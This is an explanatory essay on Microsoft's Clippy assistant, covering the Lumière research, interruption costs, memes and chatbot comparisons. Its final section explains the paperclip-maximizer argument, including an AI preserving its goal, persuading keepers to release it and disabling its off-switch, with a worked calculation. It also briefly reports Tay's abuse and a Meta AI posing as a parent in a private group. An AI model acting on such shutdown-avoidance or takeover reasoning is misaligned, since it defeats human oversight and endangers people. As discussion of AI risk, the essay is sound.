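# Clippy, Microsoft's Office assistant, as a symbol of intrusive and sinister AI

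## What Clippy was and why users disliked it

Clippy is the popular name of Clippit, an animated paperclip with large eyes and heavy eyebrows that offered help to users of Microsoft Office from 1997. It was the default character of the Office Assistant, a help feature that answered typed questions and also displayed unrequested tips. The best known of these tips appeared when someone began a letter. Microsoft switched the feature off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007. People now use the name for any software helper that interrupts, for an imagined AI that turns the world into paperclips and, more fondly, for older software that was at worst annoying. These uses all depend on an idea of what the original did, and the popular idea is partly mistaken, because the pop-up people remember was probably Clippy's least intelligent feature.

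### From Microsoft Bob to the Office "guru"

Clippy came out of Microsoft Bob, a failed program for home computers that launched in January 1995 and covered the Windows desktop with a cartoon house. Users clicked on a pad of paper to write a letter or on a checkbook to do their accounts, and a puppy gave guidance. Adults found Bob belittling, according to *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a piece from SIGCIS, a society of computing historians. Microsoft then moved Bob's animated helpers into Office.

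Steven Sinofsky, a manager on the Office team, explains the reasoning behind the move in his online memoir *Hardcore Software*. By the mid-1990s Office had so many commands that customers wrote in to request features it already had. People relied on the office "guru", the one colleague who had mastered the software, and Sinofsky's team set out to build that guru into the product. Office 95 already had a feature for understanding questions in ordinary words, the Answer Wizard. But a guru also watches over your shoulder and sees where you went wrong, so the team turned to Microsoft Research for help with that.

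The paperclip, drawn by the illustrator Kevan Atteberry, was meant to make the guru calming and pleasant company. Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, veterans of Disney's animated films, advised the team to treat the character's small window as a stage. Bill Gates called the idea "the clown", with an expletive before "clown", and the team based its internal code name on the full phrase. Sinofsky thought the riskiest decision was to have the character also deliver Office's ordinary messages, even the question of whether to save a file. As a result, people who never wanted a tip still had to deal with Clippy during routine work.

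### How Lumière guessed what a user needed

Microsoft Research began the research half of the project, called Lumière, in 1993. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe the prototype they built for the Excel spreadsheet program. Its main component is a Bayesian user model, a program that uses a person's actions to estimate the probability of each thing they might want.

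The researchers worked with the Excel developers on a special version of the program that reported to the prototype which menus the user visited, which dialog boxes opened and closed, and which cells or charts the user selected. The team used a small purpose-built language to combine these events into patterns closer to human behavior, such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The language's operators included one for a pause of at least *t* seconds and another for events in a given order.

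The model then reasoned backwards from behavior to need. Suppose that people who need help with a chart are likelier than others to search several menus and then stop. Seeing someone search and stop should raise the probability of that need, by Bayes' rule:

P(need | actions) = P(actions | need) × P(need) / P(actions)

Experts supplied the model's probabilities. The model allowed for explanations other than needing help, since a pause can mean that the user is stuck or just distracted by something away from the screen. It gave older actions less weight than recent ones, in some cases with a half-life measured in the number of actions the user had taken since.

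Lumiere produced a ranking of the user's likely needs and a separate probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When that probability rose above a threshold set by the user, a small window opened with a suggestion. It opened, for example, for a user who had searched through several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused. Horvitz's web page *Lumiere Project* describes a slider that appeared with every such window and ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The window left the cursor in the document, and if the user ignored it, it disappeared after a short apology.

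Before building the model, the researchers checked whether people could do the job. Volunteers of varying skill worked through Excel tasks while a human expert in a soundproofed room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor beside the user. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was following their work. The experts did not know what tasks the volunteers had been given. They could work out what users were trying to do, sometimes with an "Aha!" after a period of confusion, but they were typically unsure both of the goal and of whether advice would be useful.

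Bad advice misled users. They read it carefully, took it seriously although they knew the system was experimental, and began trying out the features it mentioned. The expert saw this, concluded that the guess had been right, and sent more of the same. Over time the experts became cautious. They held back, wrote conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...") and broke their advice into small steps. Horvitz and colleagues give no counts or error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, misleading users in this way is worse than showing them a box they wave away, which is how Clippy is usually pictured.

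The team also wanted more evidence than a mouse and keyboard can provide, but none of their work on this reached Office 97. Their diagram of the ideal system includes signs of need that a video camera and microphone might pick up. The paper ends with their ongoing work on vision and gaze tracking. They reasoned that even a rough idea of where a person is looking helps to show what has their attention.

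### What Microsoft shipped

Much else failed to reach it too. Horvitz and colleagues set out the differences themselves, with some evident regret:

| | Lumière/Excel prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| The user's skill | A lasting profile, which changed as the user completed tasks or read help topics | No profile |
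| Actions considered | Combinations of events over time | A small set of simple actions, most recent only |
| Typed questions | Weighed together with recent actions | Handled without regard to recent actions |
| Unasked help | When the probability of its being welcome passed the user's threshold | No use of the probabilities |

The part of the research that survived was used when the user clicked on the character. Sinofsky's *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft blog post written while his team was building Office 2007, gives the simple example of someone who chooses Print, cancels, chooses Print again and then clicks on the Assistant, which suggests help with printing. Microsoft Research's page on *The Lumiere Project* accordingly describes the prototypes as the basis for "components of" the Assistant, which is more careful than the 1998 paper's abstract, where they are the basis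 for the whole Assistant.

Microsoft's *WD97*, a support article for Word 97, says that when a user types a salutation such as "Dear Mom," and presses Enter, the Assistant usually responds with "It looks like you're writing a letter. Would you like help?" Microsoft's *WD2000* repeats this for the next version, and Sinofsky remembers the same sequence, starting from a new document. Horvitz writes that the Office team used a "relatively simple rule-based system" to make the character appear with tips, and that the researchers worried when they heard of the plan. The Economist's *In praise of Bayes* (2000) also said that a non-Bayesian method determined when the paperclip popped up on its own.

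The letter prompt was therefore almost certainly a fixed rule, with no estimate of whether this particular person wanted help. Some doubt remains because none of these sources gives the rule itself, and "usually" leaves room for conditions that Microsoft did not describe. Sinofsky complicates this slightly by writing that the Bayesian work was meant to offer suggestions "either proactively or on request", and by blaming the AI for poor timing. But he is describing what the team hoped for, two decades later, while the 1998 paper describes the product and was written by the people who built the model, about a year after the product's release.

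### The price of an unwanted offer

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out in general form a problem that a fixed rule skips, which is how a program should decide whether to act when it is unsure of the user's goal. The user either has the goal in question or does not, and the program either acts or does nothing, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a value to the user. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing depend on the probability that the user has the goal, and they are equal at one probability. The program should act only when the probability is above that threshold.

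The formula is short. Say that help saves *B* seconds when the user wants it and costs *C* seconds when the user does not, and let *p* be the probability that the user wants it. The average gain from an offer is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and this is positive only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Clippy's help with a letter saves 60 seconds for someone who wants it, and that everyone else spends 5 seconds reading and dismissing the offer. The offer saves time on average only if more than 5/65 of the people who see it, or about 7.7 percent, want help. If one in fifty people who type "Dear" and press Enter wants help, each appearance saves an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 seconds and wastes an average of 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 seconds. That is a net loss of 3.7 seconds per appearance, even though the offer is very useful to the few people who want it.

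Lumière was meant to use further evidence to decide whether to offer help. If a long pause after the salutation were five times as common among people who want help as among those who do not, the odds that a typist who pauses wants help would rise from 1:49 to 5:49, or a probability of about 9.3 percent. That is above the threshold for making an offer, which would now save about a second on average. Past refusals would lower the probability. Someone who has turned down ten offers is presumably less than 2 percent likely to want help, but a rule that does not take refusals into account treats the eleventh letter the same as the first.

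The invented numbers probably make Clippy look better than it was. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm the more deeply a person is concentrating on something else, and the hidden-expert study found that some people lose far more than the time it takes to close a box, because they follow the advice. The benefit was also doubtful. Sinofsky concedes that anyone who accepted the letter offer got an "incredibly complicated wizard" full of options that mostly went unused. If the wizard saved 20 seconds instead of 60, the threshold would rise to 20 percent.

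### Interruption, memory and the off switch

One user, quoted in Georgia Tech lecture slides on interface agents, complained that Clippy slowed everything down and gave bad advice, and eventually typed into it, "How do I make you go away?" InternetNews' *Microsoft Promoting Office XP's Usability With Web Campaign* singled out the experience of a reporter writing a story on deadline.

Clippy's lack of memory made its interruptions worse. Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor of communication whom Microsoft consulted about Clippy in 1998, complains in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that it kept offering to help with letters however often the user refused, and gave the same useless answer when a question was rephrased. Office must have tracked which tips it had shown, since Better Solutions' *Using the Office Assistant* lists a button that lets tips the user has already seen appear again, but this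 fell far short of learning who the user was.

Clippy was fiddly to get rid of. The obvious command, "Hide the Office Assistant", lasted only until the user next opened Word, and turning it off for good meant finding a separate checkbox, as Better Solutions explains. Removing it completely from Office 97 took more work. Microsoft's *OFF97* instructs users to run the setup program and then delete the character files by hand. For Office XP, Microsoft admits in *OFFXP* that people with small or cluttered screens may find the Assistant "too obtrusive" and lists thirteen checkboxes for adjusting it. To make it appear only in answer to a question, users had to clear three of them and keep a fourth on. One of the thirteen stopped the character from covering the text the user was editing.

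*Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz's senior thesis at Stanford, combined theory, interviews with Word users and an experiment that compared different on-screen agents. According to the Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz wanted to know whether Clippy was a bad concept from the start or had been badly executed. He concluded that both were true. He thought that an agent should leave users feeling in control and follow human etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. Its main fault was offering help with letters when users hadn't asked for it. The experiment also found that people's reactions depended on what they took the agent to be. Its label, whether it looked like a character and whether it told jokes all affected their reactions, and these influences interacted.

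Swartz's thesis, quoted in Nova's *About why people hate Clippy* (2009), reports from interviews that beginners, the people Clippy was for, were unsure what it was supposed to do, while fairly experienced users blamed it for things that Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting. The experienced users' mistake is easy to understand, since Microsoft's support articles list several prompts in which the Assistant announces that Word can turn typed dashes into a bulleted list or a heading border. Clippy represented whatever the software did uninvited, so some of the anger at it was misplaced.

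### Was the face the mistake?

Nass had his own theory about why Clippy angered users, and an awkward connection to the product. He and his Stanford colleague Byron Reeves had spent years arguing that people treat computers socially without meaning to. In *Social and Natural Interfaces*, Nass and Reeves (1997) write that all people "expect computers to obey a wide range of social and natural ...". Stanford News' *Social science research influences computer product design* reported in 1995 that Microsoft Bob was based on this research. Nass and Reeves later advised the Office team.

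The software designer Alan Cooper thought Microsoft had drawn the wrong conclusion, a "tragic misunderstanding" in the words of a television interview that DonHopkins quotes on Hacker News. If people already respond to the computer as though it were a person, Cooper argued, adding a little person to the screen gains nothing and interrupts the user's conversation with the machine.

Nass accepted the premise and blamed Clippy's manners. Judged as an acquaintance, Clippy was oblivious because it repeated itself, ignored refusals and never learned anyone's name. To show Microsoft that its manners could be fixed without better AI, Nass built a version that asked after each suggestion whether it had helped. If the user clicked "no", the paperclip acted indignant on the user's behalf and opened an email of complaint to Microsoft's support manager. Nass reports that the twenty-five people he showed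 it to loved it, including one avowed Clippy hater. Microsoft was impressed but did not ship it.

That evidence is thin, because Nass describes no comparison group and no measure of whether anyone worked faster, and users may tire of a joke at Microsoft's expense once they have seen it many times. It does suggest that an animated paperclip is not unbearable in itself. But in an experiment described in Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy*, people enjoyed a computer game less when their help came from a humanlike helper than when it came from a faceless one. The researchers traced the difference to a weaker sense of autonomy. This is closer to Cooper's position, although a game is a hard test for any helper because people play partly for the satisfaction of managing alone. Swartz's "both" still looks like the best reading, since a face leads users to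 expect tact and the letter prompt was tactless.

### Who was to blame

Sinofsky disputes that the idea was foolish. His team began intensive testing in early 1994 and repeated the tests in Japan and Europe. Watching from behind one-way glass, they saw users react with surprise and, more often than most people would now believe, praise. He acknowledges that failed features are often said to have tested well, but insists that this one did. The trouble started with technically expert users, who either wanted to turn the assistant off at once or said politely that it might suit somebody else. He came to see them as gatekeepers for any feature. The early tests may also have missed the main problem, because a single session shows the charm of an animated paperclip, while the irritation Nass described comes from getting the same offer for months. Sinofsky himself calls the letter prompt "really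 the mistake".

The researchers complained that Office had used too little of their work. On his page, Horvitz says they had hoped future versions would let the Bayesian model decide when the assistant should appear, in windows that users would not have to dismiss. Sinofsky recalls an interview with The Economist in which the researcher behind the Bayesian technology "turned on us", and says it hurt because the feature was as much the researchers' work as his team's. If he means the September 2000 article, he remembers it as harsher than it was. The Economist mentioned the complaint in one bracketed sentence and attributed to Horvitz only some remarks about future products.

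Nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment now, because Microsoft never sold a version of Clippy that used Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt. The threshold argument favors Horvitz on the letter prompt, since a model that counted refusals, or just a slider, would have stopped the prompt for most people. It is less clear whether such a model would have been helpful. The prototype covered some forty problems in one program, while Office had thousands, and the human experts in Horvitz's own study struggled to work out what users wanted from what they saw on a screen. Sinofsky may well be right that there were too many commands and decisions for the AI of the time to give useful help.

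### Unemployment and removal

Microsoft improved the Assistant for Office 2000 and then used its unpopularity in advertising. In a press release of April 11, Microsoft (2001) said that Clippy would be off by default in Office XP, though "diehard supporters" could turn it back on. Product manager Lisa Gurry said the new software was so easy to use that Clippy was "no longer necessary, or useful". A website, officeclippy.com, showed cartoons of Clippy out of work, voiced by the comedian Gilbert Gottfried, and had a game in which players attacked Clippys with office supplies. The site also broadcast users' complaints, one of which WNYC's *Mr. Clippy* (2001) played on the radio: "Is there any way to turn that moronic paper clip off?!" According to Computerwoche's *Microsoft turns 35*, the site drew some 22 million page views. At the launch in New York on May 31, Gates and Jeff Bezos of Amazon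 gave a costumed Clippy a shirt and said goodbye. Newcomb's *Microsoft Revived and Killed Clippy* (2019) includes a photograph of the scene.

Not all users disliked Clippy. The Harvard Crimson reported that by 2005 Harvard students had founded one Facebook group to curse the paperclip and another to praise its "Cuteness and Niceness". Sinofsky wrote that Microsoft still got letters from people who loved "the little guy". Students had asked him sarcastic questions about Clippy for years on university recruiting trips, but around 2002 or 2003 they began telling him that they missed it or the dog, another of the Assistant's characters. Office 2007, released in January of that year, had no Assistant.

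## The catchphrase joke and the comparison with chatbots

Since Microsoft dropped the Office Assistant, people have used "Clippy" to mean any helper that tracks what they are doing and interrupts with help they don't want. They have applied the name to nearly every assistant Microsoft has released since, often through a joke that is now better known than the software.

### How the joke works

Newcomb notes that the sarcastic memes all begin with "It looks like you're trying to…". Like Clippy's original letter prompt, they combine a correct observation, a wrong reading of the situation and a cheerful offer. Clippy was usually right that the user was writing a letter, but wrong to assume that the user wanted help. Joke writers keep the observation and the cheerful tone, but replace the letter with something for which an offer of help would be absurd or horrible.

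A good example comes from *Wait Wait... Don't Tell Me!*, a comedy news quiz on American public radio, which taped a show in Seattle in June 2008, the week Bill Gates left Microsoft. Paula Poundstone, one of the panelists, had never heard of Clippy. In the transcript, NPR's *Clippy And Paula* (2013), the panelists imagine somebody driving Clippy out to the woods. Adam Felber, playing the paperclip, remarks on all the trees, offers to help with the digging and takes a baseball bat as a sign that someone wants to learn baseball. Then Paul Provenza uses the catchphrase, "It looks like you're digging a grave," and adds, "Is this a business grave or a personal grave?", the kind of question found in a letter template. Clippy recognizes that someone is digging a grave but not that the grave is apparently for Clippy. When the show asked listeners for their favorite moments in 2013, they nominated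 this one most often.

Clippy jokes were violent from early on, though at first Clippy was the victim. According to Know Your Meme's *Clippy*, Microsoft's own product managers used a little Visual Basic code to stage an "execution" at a 1998 developers' conference in Denver, where the character said "I'm melting, I'm melting" and disappeared. In 2001, product manager Lisa Gurry told WNYC Studios that the research behind Microsoft's anti-Clippy advertising was mostly anecdotal, and mentioned a Conan O'Brien sketch in which someone had shot Clippy. Gizmodo describes a later *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which a push pin named Pushie interrupts a man writing to a college friend, and the man looks for a "murder Pushie" option.

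Clippy is only a pest in these sketches, where the danger comes from the people. A small change to the formula makes Clippy itself the threat and the joke more sinister. Clippy now notices a wish or a fear that the user has told nobody about, rather than something on the page, and cheerfully offers to help with it. Unlike the paperclip at the graveside, which understood too little, this one understands a great deal but still doesn't know when to stay quiet.

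### A study of 1,148 memes

Both versions appear in Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019), *Intelligent Failures*, a conference paper on why a disliked character from discontinued software had such a lively afterlife. Nancy Baym worked at Microsoft Research, and the other three researchers worked at universities. They searched for "Clippy" on Know Your Meme, Me.me, Tumblr, Instagram and Reddit and extracted 3,016 images. They then manually removed irrelevant pictures, such as hair clips, and images that used Clippy only as retro decoration. The paper reports a collection of 1,148 memes, 340 of them unique, but says the team coded 354 images and does not explain the small difference.

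The categories came out of the images themselves, in repeated rounds of sorting. There were fourteen, and a meme could belong to several at once:

| What the researchers coded | Categories |
|---|---|
| Clippy's character | Mean or snarky; mechanistic; nice or earnest |
| Its surroundings or "friends" | AI assistants; internet and fan culture; Microsoft |
| What it offers to help with | Bodily functions; conceptual or political concerns; creative output; dark temptations; life and work skills |
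| How others see it | Annoying; omnipotent; pitiful |

Finally, the team compared the categories with the psychologist Howard Gardner's list of separate intelligences. The two most relevant are intrapersonal intelligence, which is understanding of oneself, and interpersonal intelligence, which is awareness of other people's feelings. Baym and colleagues found that the humor depends on giving Clippy too much of one kind of intelligence and too little of another. The Clippy of the memes often has access to the user's most private thoughts, but it lacks interpersonal intelligence and gets between the user and everyone else. It is most capable when it helps users express scorn for other people or tempts them towards self-destruction, and it is useless for almost anything else.

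This fits the grave joke well, and it explains how the same character can seem both pitiful and omnipotent. The evidence is weaker for the paper's larger claim, that Clippy memes are a way of criticizing Alexa, Siri and Cortana. The researchers themselves point out that a meme in which Clippy behaved like a good assistant would be a bad meme, so jokes about Clippy will show a failing assistant whatever their makers think of Alexa. The paper also doesn't report how many memes fell into each category, so readers can't tell how common the ones that put Clippy beside other AI assistants were. And unlike Clippy, the voice assistants of 2019 mostly waited for someone to call them.

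The observation that Clippy's failure to adapt gives it a personality is more persuasive. Baym and colleagues find Clippy more endearing, at least in retrospect, than its smoother successors. They contrast a paperclip that is male or has no gender with the pliant, female-voiced assistants that came later.

### From Microsoft's bots to Mico

Each time Microsoft announces an assistant, people compare it to Clippy. In March 2016 the company presented chatbots for jobs such as booking hotel rooms and buying shirts at its Build conference. Ingram (2016) wrote in *Hi, My Name Is Clippy* that anyone of a certain age could think only of a souped-up Clippy. The headline continued "You Look Like You Want to Buy Something", which changes the catchphrase so that the offer serves the seller. A week earlier Microsoft had released Tay, a bot meant to talk like a teenage girl, which was producing racist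 abuse in less than 24 hours. People naturally group Tay with Clippy as an embarrassment, though Clippy had nearly the opposite fault, since it learned almost nothing from its users and Tay picked up far too much.

Microsoft, meanwhile, made its own jokes with the character. It put Clippy in Ribbon Hero 2, a 2011 game that taught people where to find commands in Office. In 2019 Clippy appeared in material for Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, but was gone within a day. Newcomb quotes a spokesperson's explanation that Clippy "has been trying to get his job back since 2001", and counts more than 1,900 votes on a petition to bring it back. In 2021 Microsoft promised a Clippy emoji. The name still attracted enough interest in October 2026 for someone to hijack Microsoft's X account and promote a Clippy cryptocurrency.

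Chatbots built on large language models spread the comparison beyond Microsoft. Prospect's *Are there any humans left on the internet?* (2024), a column about the AI features that Meta and Google had added to products people already used, declared, "In 2024, Clippy is everywhere." It combines complaints about bad advice and intrusion. Google's search summaries had told people to eat a small rock every day and to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Meta's AI had joined a conversation in a private parenting group, described itself as the parent of a gifted and disabled child and recommended New York schools, which was intrusive regardless of whether the recommendations were good.

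Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company that competes with Microsoft, has made the comparison most persistently. Copilot is "basically the new Microsoft Clippy", he said in a Bloomberg interview in September 2024, quoted by Rogelberg (2024) in *Marc Benioff blasts Microsoft’s Copilot AI tool as the next ‘Clippy’*. Salesforce had introduced a rival, Agentforce, the week before. On October 17 Benioff wrote on X that Copilot "just doesn't work", lacked accuracy and was "more like Clippy 2.0", according to the fuller text in ITPro. He cited a survey of 132 IT leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which only 6 percent had finished a Copilot pilot project and were moving to wide use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff blasts rival Microsoft’s ‘disappointing’ Copilot*, reports both the survey and Microsoft's defense that large subscriptions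 had doubled.

Benioff's complaints about accuracy, leaking data and poor value for money have little to do with Clippy's actual fault, which was interrupting people. Microsoft's chief scientist, Jamie Teevan, came closer to describing that fault by saying that the company wanted to avoid a nagging assistant like Clippy as it developed its AI agents.

Benioff called Copilot "Clippy 2.0" again in February 2026, this time to sell Slackbot, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude. In *Benioff Calls Copilot “Clippy 2.0”… Again, Says Slackbot Solves Customer Context Gaps* (Fisher, 2026), a Slack manager says that other AI tools make users explain what they are working on, while Slackbot already has that information. Slackbot is being sold as the remedy for Clippy, but Sinofsky's team wanted to build the same kind of assistant in the 1990s, an office expert that watched users work.

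Microsoft invited the comparison itself in October 2025 when it gave Copilot's voice mode a face called Mico, an animated orb that changed color, reacted to the mood of a conversation and put on glasses to help with studying. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft vice president, joked to Warren in *Meet Mico, Microsoft’s AI version of Clippy* that "Clippy walked so that we could run." Users who tapped Mico enough times turned it into the paperclip, a hidden joke described in MacRumors' *Microsoft's Clippy Returns as Easter Egg in 'Humanist AI' Copilot Update* (2025). Andreou told the Associated Press that Microsoft wanted neither a faceless assistant nor an AI girlfriend. According to the agency's story, published in The Star as *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (2025), one big difference from Clippy was that Mico was easy to shut off.

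Ten months later, in August 2026, Microsoft removed Mico from voice mode and kept it only as a tutor in a study feature called Learn Live, according to Begeek's *Mico perd sa place dans Copilot Voice et rejoint Learn Live* (2026). In *Farewell, Mico*, Bishop (2026) listed it among Microsoft's discontinued characters, along with Bob, Clippy and Cortana.

Microsoft dropped Mico while merging its consumer Copilot app with the version for work, and it dropped group chats, podcasts and several other features at the same time, so the decision doesn't show that users had rejected another Clippy. PCWPlus' *Tíz hónap után száműzi a Microsoft a Copilot kabaláját* describes a shift from friendly conversation partner to a tool for real work. Mico was also cute like Clippy and shared some of its ancestry, but it didn't interrupt people, because it appeared only to those who had chosen to talk to Copilot.

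### Capable and still unwelcome

People who call a chatbot "Clippy" may mean that it is just as incapable, or that it is just as intrusive. The first criticism is wrong about the systems of 2026. Clippy recognized a salutation and opened a template, while a current assistant can write the letter, summarize the correspondence that led to it and write a program to send it to a thousand people. These systems still make mistakes, some of them serious, but in work that Clippy could not have started. Benioff's own product, Slackbot, also runs on a large language model, which is an argument against the comparison.

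A small experiment shows why the charge of intrusiveness doesn't depend on an assistant's capability. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested an AI helper called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, which means getting several processes to run at once without interfering with each other. PEARL had access to the state of the player's board. It looked up expert notes on the player's latest move, found boards by earlier players that had similar connections, and used a language model to turn all this into advice. By default it did so every time the player made a new link on the board, with no minimum interval between messages. Players could turn off the unrequested advice in a sidebar.

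Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with Community, an older tool that displayed other players' solutions and left players to interpret them. Each session lasted twenty minutes. At least five participants minimized or abandoned PEARL. On a seven-point scale, participants rated PEARL's usefulness at 4.57 on average, compared with 4.98 for Community. PEARL also scored higher on a standard measure of frustration, at 56.5 compared with 43.2.

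Four of the ten objected to help they had not asked for. One said PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another complained of getting feedback on unfinished changes. But both were also among the four who thought PEARL did something useful that Community could not. The first liked that its advice was based on "exactly where your stuff is right now", and the second found it "more helpful as a companion". They rarely objected to what the advice said. Li and colleagues call this the "Clippy failure mode" and recommend that such helpers wait for the player to start the conversation.

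PEARL's timing was as crude as that of Clippy's letter prompt. Although it had a language model, a library of expert notes and a view of the whole board, a fixed rule triggered its advice regardless of whether the player wanted it at that moment. With the same rule, a more capable model would have interrupted just as often.

With only ten players, the study can't establish how common the reaction is. It also had no version of PEARL that spoke only on request, so it can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of the two tools' other differences. Some complaints were about content. One player received a message about an element already removed from the board, and another said the answers followed the same script every time. As in the earlier experiment on humanlike helpers, the setting was a game, which is a hard test. The study also doesn't show which tool taught people more, because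 they took a single test after using both.

### The case for speaking first

Waiting for a question also has drawbacks, because the user has to notice that they need help, know that help exists and work out how to ask for it. One of PEARL's critics admitted to "not always reaching out for help first", and an assistant that only waits may never help such a person.

Programming is a better place than a game to look for the benefits, because people at work usually want to finish their tasks. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 people programmed with three versions of an AI assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second also started conversations and changed code on its own initiative, at moments when the programmer seemed to be between tasks. The third did all this and had a visible cursor that showed where it was working and what it was doing. It could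 also attach its messages to particular lines of code.

People worked more efficiently with the version that took the initiative than with the one that waited, and they spent less time interpreting its responses. But it also disrupted their work and left them unsure what the AI was doing. Adding the cursor and the attached messages significantly reduced the disruption, and people said it felt more like working with a partner than using a tool. So proactive help can be worth the disruption, and making the helper more visible can make it less annoying. Clippy was also very visible, but users couldn't tell from its eyebrows what the software was about to do. Even with the improvements, participants were ambivalent. Many liked handing over the low-level work, while some felt they no longer understood their own code and worried about maintaining it.

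In *A humble Clippy for AI*, Gilot goes further and argues that chatbot users need the interruption itself. A chatbot that invents legal precedents sounds as confident as one that cites real ones, so something ought to pop up and suggest a pause. Horvitz's threshold gives this idea some support. Suppose a warning takes 5 seconds to read and catching an invented precedent saves two hours (7,200 seconds). The warning is then worth showing if the chance of catching one is above 5/7,205, or about 0.07 percent. But people learn to dismiss a box they see after every answer, and once they stop reading it, it no longer helps them catch errors.

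By the same arithmetic, assistants that act without asking need a higher chance of being right. Clippy's unwanted offer wasted only a few seconds, so in the invented example from the letter prompt, offering help was worthwhile if the chance that the user wanted it was above about 8 percent. If an AI agent edits a program uninvited, and a good edit saves one minute while an unwanted one takes two minutes to find and undo, the edit is worthwhile only if the chance that it is good is above 67 percent.

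## Clippy as the paperclip-maximizing AI

In writing about AI risk, "Clippy" is the nickname of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which destroys everything else to do it. This Clippy is extremely capable. People who use the name mostly take the argument behind it seriously, even when they joke about the paperclips.

### The argument, premise by premise

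The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example while he was at Oxford. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discusses "superintelligence", by which he means an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, social skills included. Paperclips take up two sentences of the paper. The reasoning around them goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would be very powerful. It could bring about almost any outcome and block attempts to interfere, perhaps even from an isolated computer, by persuading its keepers to release it.
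2. Its goal could be anything. Intelligence does not bring human motives with it, so an AI could want only paperclips.
3. It would keep that goal. Switching to another would lead to fewer paperclips, and the AI judges every option by the goal it has now.
4. Matter, energy and its own survival would all help it make paperclips.
5. A well-meaning team of programmers could give it such a goal by mistake.

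The AI might then turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, even though neither it nor anyone else in the story is malicious.

Bostrom's 2003 paper leaves the fourth premise mostly unstated. The premise is a case of what people now call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps running, and that there is a 10 percent chance its owners will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it loses 100,000 paperclips on average. If disabling the switch takes effort that could have made 1,000 paperclips, the AI still makes 99,000 more on average by disabling it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't bring the coffee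 if you're dead" applies the same reasoning to an AI that fetches coffee.

The calculation assumes that the attempt succeeds. An AI that would probably be caught and then certainly switched off makes more paperclips by behaving well. So the argument depends heavily on the first premise, and a weak maximizer might look perfectly cooperative.

A paperclip maximizer endangers people because it can use them as raw material. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked the economist Bryan Caplan to accept or deny the premise that the maximizer "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's opening premise too "jargony" to judge.

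That opening premise was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky defends it in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript published by his research institute, MIRI. In his thought experiment, a visitor from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would still grow food, do research and defend themselves, because these all lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky claims that an AI could be just as effective while wanting the paperclips for their own sake.

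Harris raised an objection from the physicist David Deutsch, who expects AIs to be an extension of humanity and to inherit its values, as children do. Yudkowsky replied that this is a question about what certain programs do when someone switches them on, so nobody can settle it by defining terms. The visitor's offer shows that a clever paperclip maker is possible, but it doesn't settle Deutsch's objection, which is about the AIs people will build.

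### Where the paperclips came from

Neither Bostrom's nor Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip example mentions Microsoft. Bostrom's paper gives no source for it. When Harris asked who had thought of it, Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but added that it could still be Bostrom. Yudkowsky had mentioned an intelligence devoted to making infinitely many paperclips in a post to the Extropians mailing list on March 11, 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. Bostrom must have written the paper some time before presenting it, so it is unclear which of them used the example first.

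By Yudkowsky's account, the original paperclips were tiny molecules that happened to be shaped like paperclips, not office supplies. Someone had argued that humans should not constrain minds smarter than their own, because whatever those minds made would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that an AI might end up with an essentially random goal, best satisfied by such molecules. He chose paperclips because he wanted an object that would still seem pointless however long anyone looked at it. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a similar reason, that paperclips carry little sense of danger or emotion.

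These reasons are enough to explain the choice of paperclips without Microsoft. There is no evidence that Clippy influenced the example, though someone inventing it in 2003 could have had the Office Assistant in mind.

Yudkowsky also objects to the popular version, in which a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips and it takes over the universe. He considers this a Hollywood plot that depends on someone being stupid. He worries instead that developers will choose a sensible goal and the AI will acquire a different one. An article on the forum LessWrong calls the factory version a failure of "outer alignment", meaning people specified the wrong goal, and Yudkowsky's version a failure of "inner alignment", meaning the AI's internal processes settled on some other goal. Better instructions would help only with failures of outer alignment.

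### A paperclip maximizer joins the forum

A member of LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, combined the thought experiment with the Office character by posting as Clippy, a paperclip maximizer that had not yet become superintelligent. The posts date from about 2010 and 2011, and the comments continue until about 2013.

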